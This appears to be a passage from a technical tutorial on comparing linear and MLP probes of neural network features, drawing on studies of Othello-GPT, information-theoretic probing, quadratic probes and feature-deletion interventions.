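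Larger datasets don't always show whether a linear probe or an MLP is more accurate. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression and an MLP with 20 hidden units on BERT features to detect sentences with two words swapped. Their average accuracies differed by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on dataset size, and even about 16,400 test examples were not enough to distinguish the two classifiers reliably.

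## What a difference between the two heads says about the network

Even a fair comparison between the two heads doesn't settle what the pretrained network computes. A researcher who trains both as probes on the same features can get four results, and each supports a weaker conclusion when labels are scarce:

| Result | With many examples | With few examples | Test that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
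| Both succeed equally | A weighted sum recovers the property, and a hidden layer finds nothing more | A weighted sum recovers the property, but a nonlinear pattern may explain the remaining errors | Plant a nonlinear pattern and see whether the MLP learns it |
| Only the MLP succeeds | The features determine the property, but the network may supply only its ingredients | The same, if the lead holds on new examples and the linear head has converged | Change the labels, or fit the linear head within subgroups |
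| Both fail | Neither head can extract the property from this layer and position | Almost nothing | Plant a pattern, collect more labels, try other layers |
| The MLP does worse | Something went wrong in training the MLP | The MLP overfitted | Increase its weight decay, or start it from the linear head |

None of the four shows whether the network uses the property. Testing that requires an intervention, which means changing the features and measuring the effect on the output.

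### When both heads succeed equally

A tie between the two heads is evidence that the network encodes a property linearly only if the MLP had enough examples to find a nonlinear code if one existed. In the earlier exclusive-or task, the features determined every label exactly, but with 32 examples and a faint signal, both heads still scored 50% on new data.

A high score for the linear head is good evidence that the information is linearly accessible, whatever the MLP scores. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained both kinds of probe to identify the spatial relation. The linear probes were nearly perfect and matched the nonlinear ones, and Tehenan and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the relations linearly. The linear result would have supported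 that conclusion on its own, though the task may require little more than recognising the word "above".

Being able to read a property with a linear head also doesn't imply that the features have a simple linear geometry. Tehenan and colleagues compared the average vector for "diagonally above and to the right" with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Across four such diagonals, the angle between that average and the sum had a mean of 67° in the full feature space and 6° after they projected the vectors onto a few high-variance directions.

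A tie at 75% is much harder to interpret. The linear head has found something, but the MLP's failure to improve on it doesn't mean that the other 25% is noise. To find out whether the MLP could have done better, a researcher can plant a pattern that is known to be nonlinear:

1. Choose two yes-or-no properties that a linear probe reads well from the same features, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense and whether its subject is plural.
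2. Label each example by whether exactly one of the two is true.
3. Train the MLP on these labels with the same number of examples and the same search over settings as in the real task.

If the MLP stays at chance on labels that follow a planted nonlinear pattern, its failure to beat the linear head on the real labels is not evidence against a nonlinear code. If it learns the planted pattern, that failure is some evidence against a nonlinear code, although a real nonlinear pattern could still be weaker or more complicated than the planted one.

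### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which only the MLP succeeded involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It had eight layers and 512 features per position, and it was never given the rules or shown the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

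Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the accuracies at the best layer, in per cent:

| Head | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| MLP | 74.6 | 98.3 |

The MLP's lead was about one point on the random network and nearly 19 on the trained one. Over 100 repetitions, the standard deviations were below a tenth of a point. The hidden layer was therefore using something the network had learned, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

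Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation after noticing neurons that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. To convert this into a colour, a probe also has to take account of whose turn it is. Let ownership be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, let turn be 1 for black and −1 for white, and let colour be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then

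colour = ownership × turn.

Colour is again an exclusive-or, here of ownership and turn, so if each side is to move half the time, neither alone predicts colour. A linear head can still detect which squares are empty. About 53% of them are, so a head that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 76.5%. The linear probes on the trained network scored between 76.9% and 79.6%, close to the score from occupancy alone. Nanda suspects that the MLP extracted ownership and turn and combined them.

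In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty". Without changing the network or the form of the probe, this raised the accuracy of linear probes at the best layer from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that an MLP reached with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that they all learn the board's layout.

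These probes had plenty of data. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training, and their linear probes converged after about 100,000 samples. Li and colleagues report an 80:20 split between training and validation, but not the total amount of data.

With only a few dozen positions, the same comparison would probably have been misleading. If the 64 squares have perpendicular directions of equal strength, each can account for at most 1/64 of the vector's squared length, or about 1.6%. Suppose the direction for whose turn it is has the same strength. By the calculation used for the earlier exclusive-or task, a wide MLP trained on 32 positions in which the square is occupied would then predict the disc's colour with about 51% accuracy. Even if turn accounted for 20% of the squared length, the accuracy would be only about 69%. A researcher who saw 50% from the linear head and 51% from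 the MLP might conclude that the network doesn't track colour, or that the MLP's failure rules out a nonlinear code. But with enough data, an MLP recovers the colours almost perfectly.

### Changing the labels instead of the probe

In Othello-GPT, the MLP's lead was evidence that the features determine each disc's colour, but it was weak evidence about how the network stores the board, because the lead depended on which labels the researchers chose. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person watching the game, and Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such human preconceptions onto a network.

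They also give the example of a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance will call the representation nonlinear, while one who probes for squared distance will call it linear. "Linear" is arguably the more natural label, since the force depends on the squared distance.

When only the MLP succeeds, it makes sense to look for a variable that changes the meaning of the label. Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, and it was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once he flipped its output. If a linear head does much better within subgroups than across them, the MLP was probably combining the property with whatever defines the subgroups. This comparison is harder with few labels because each subgroup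 has only some of them. The MLP can also look better only because the linear head is undertrained, as may have happened in the galaxy study, so the linear head's convergence needs checking first.

### When both fail, or the MLP does worse

Both heads did poorly in the viewpoint study by Yang and colleagues. Their models read descriptions of someone turning left or right by multiples of 90° and had to work out what the person would see at the end. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, but in every layer they were poor at identifying the direction the person faced after the turn. MLP probes led to the same conclusions.

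The success on individual turns shows that the features and the linear training were sound, but not that an MLP could have learned to add up several turns, which is a harder, nonlinear task. The models often answered wrongly, so they may never have computed the final orientation. Scoring the probes separately on the problems that the model solved could test this. Information about the final orientation could also be at another position, since the probes read only the last token of each turn's description.

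If the MLP does worse than the linear head, the cause is nearly always how the MLP was trained. An MLP head can represent any two-class linear head, so its lower score is not evidence about how the network encodes the property. With few examples, the most likely cause is overfitting. Adding the MLP to the fitted linear head as a correction that starts at zero, with enough weight decay, should remove most of the deficit. The result is then a tie, which is as ambiguous as any other tie.

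### What "encoded" means

The two sides in the dispute over simple and complex probes mean different things by "encoded". Those who favour linear probes mean that the rest of the network can easily use the property. Most later computation starts by taking weighted sums of the features, so the next layer can access a property in a single step if a linear head can read it. A powerful probe's success doesn't show that the property is this accessible. Nanda points out that a strong enough probe on Othello-GPT could recover the list of moves and work out the board from scratch.

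Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use "encoded" to mean that the features contain information about the property. They measure this by the mutual information between the property T and the features R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the features and makes the best possible use of them. A probe's average cost per label on new examples, counted in bits as in the online code, is

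H(T | R) + the probe's own error,

where the error is never negative. Subtracting the average cost from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and their MLP's average cost on features from multilingual BERT was 0.23 bits, so the features contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

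They also reject selectivity as a way to choose probes, because it penalises memorising, and memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They propose a control that changes the features instead of the labels, replacing each word's BERT vector with one that ignores context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

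Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far an MLP can fall short of the available information. In principle, BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, so it must contain at least as much information about the tag as a fixed vector for that word. Yet in six of 11 languages, they measured less information with BERT. On Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fixed vectors from fastText, so the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error in the test set. For each estimate, they had trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the best validation score, and the Turkish training set had 37,769 labelled words. If that many examples were too few to extract all the information, an MLP trained on 40 can't rule out remaining nonlinear information.

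The argument about bounds is correct, but mutual information doesn't measure what most people want to learn from probing. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that if different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. The same is true of a network with random weights, provided it also keeps sentences distinct. Training can't add to this information, only make it easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that future work should measure ease of extraction, but they don't attempt it.

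With few labels, the two positions often lead to the same choice. The rule of taking the best-performing probe judges probes by their performance on new examples, and the linear head often does at least as well on those as the one-hidden-layer head. The linear head's score is then both a measure of what a weighted sum can extract and a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on the information in the features.

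### Principled nonlinear probes

An MLP is one of many nonlinear heads, and its width and activation are somewhat arbitrary. Lee and Kondor try to derive the right family of probes from two requirements.

One is that the conclusions shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which a network happens to store its features. They prove that if two networks always produce the same output scores, their final feature vectors are related by

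h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector, under mild conditions on the features and output weights. Any score that a probe can compute from h should therefore also be available to a probe of the same family on h′. The other requirement is limited capacity, which they define as having a finite number of basic functions from which every probe in the family is a weighted sum.

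Together, these requirements leave only polynomials up to some fixed degree. With one feature x, for example, a family that contains x² must also contain shifted copies such as (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, all of which can be built from 1, x and x². A family that contains the ReLU function max(0, x) must contain max(0, x − t) for every t, and no finite set of functions can generate all of those. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree one, and quadratic probes add squares and products of features.

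The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP heads than it may seem. An MLP head of fixed width satisfies the first requirement, because its first layer can compensate for any change of coordinates, and fails only the second. In practice, weight decay makes even a linear head depend on the coordinates, because scaling up a feature lets the head use it with a smaller weight, which is penalized less. The proof also covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor say that the symmetries in earlier layers may be different.

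A full quadratic probe on hundreds of features has far too many terms for a small dataset, so Lee and Kondor restrict it to a single product of two weighted sums plus a linear part:

(v₁·z + b₁)(v₂·z + b₂) + w·z + b.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement, using features from three sizes of a language model called Pythia. They first trained 30 linear probes for simple properties and applied them to the subject and to the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair of words. They then trained three heads on these scores to predict whether subject and verb agree in number:

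| Pythia model | Linear AUC | Full quadratic AUC | Single-product AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic head has 1,830 quadratic terms, while the single-product head has fewer than 200 weights in total. The full head's training AUC was at least 0.995, so it overfitted and missed much of a pattern it could represent. Lee and Kondor also trained a linear head and a head that multiplies features together on the raw vectors of both words. Both scored 20 to 32 points below the single-product head. Anyone who had tried only those two might have concluded that the features contain little information about agreement, when the problem was that the heads had too many weights for the data.

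This suggests a better test for a nonlinear pattern than a general MLP when labels are few. If other data are available to train linear probes for simple properties, a small quadratic head can use the probes' scores as features. Five scores give only 15 quadratic terms, which is manageable with about 100 examples. The test can find only combinations of the properties someone chose to probe.

A head's success still wouldn't show that the network computes the combination. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences to keep the heads from recognising sentences. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together, so the head must have compared them.

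### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Even a linear probe with perfect accuracy shows only that a property can be read from the features. The network may carry information that has no effect on its output, for instance as a by-product of some other computation. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the features during a run and measuring how the output changes.

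Li and colleagues did this by adjusting Othello-GPT's features until their MLP probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The drop in errors shows that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves.

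Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the features at each layer, which left 0.10 errors. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show whether a code is linear. The MLP-based method probably worked because the turn is fixed within a position, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, and vice versa.

In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it has some way of finding them that doesn't depend on the complete board. Changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions there, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network may combine several methods.

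Deleting a property is harder than changing it. A common method removes the probe's direction from the features and checks whether the network's accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result can be meaningless whether or not accuracy falls. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as the features (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover the label perfectly. Accuracy won't change if the rest of the network uses the second copy, even though the network depends on the label, and it will fall if the rest of the network uses the first, even though the label is still in the features.

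Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. After he deleted a linear probe's direction, a new linear probe recovered the original accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. He therefore deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 directions.

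On the odd-ones task and another that involves tracking reorderings of three objects, deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%, so the size of the deletion alone does not explain the damage. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions, so the deletion was often incomplete.

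In one network, removing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, about chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form, which a linear deletion can miss, as Jiang acknowledges. But the directions were removed at the last of four layers, where little computation was left to recover the answer, so the probes may also have missed a usable direction. An MLP probe on the remaining features could help distinguish these explanations, but its failure would be informative only if it had enough training examples.

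Interventions are possible with a few hundred examples. Malik and ElSherief (2026, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*) used the same repeated probing to find a set of directions from 350 maths problems, with and without an instruction such as "use emojis". In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, weakening the part of the features along those directions reduced the emoji score by 54%, and strengthening it raised the score by 71%. For an instruction to refuse requests, the changes were 4.3% and 1.1%, neither statistically significant, although linear probes had also detected that instruction.

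Deletion is less reliable than steering when labels are scarce, because the stopping rule depends on the probes. With 40 examples, new probes may fall to chance after a few deletions only because they can't find the remaining directions. If the network still works, the researcher can't tell whether it never used the property or still has most of it. It is better to find the directions using few labels but check the deletion with a larger labelled set, or to change the property instead of deleting it and see whether the output changes as expected.
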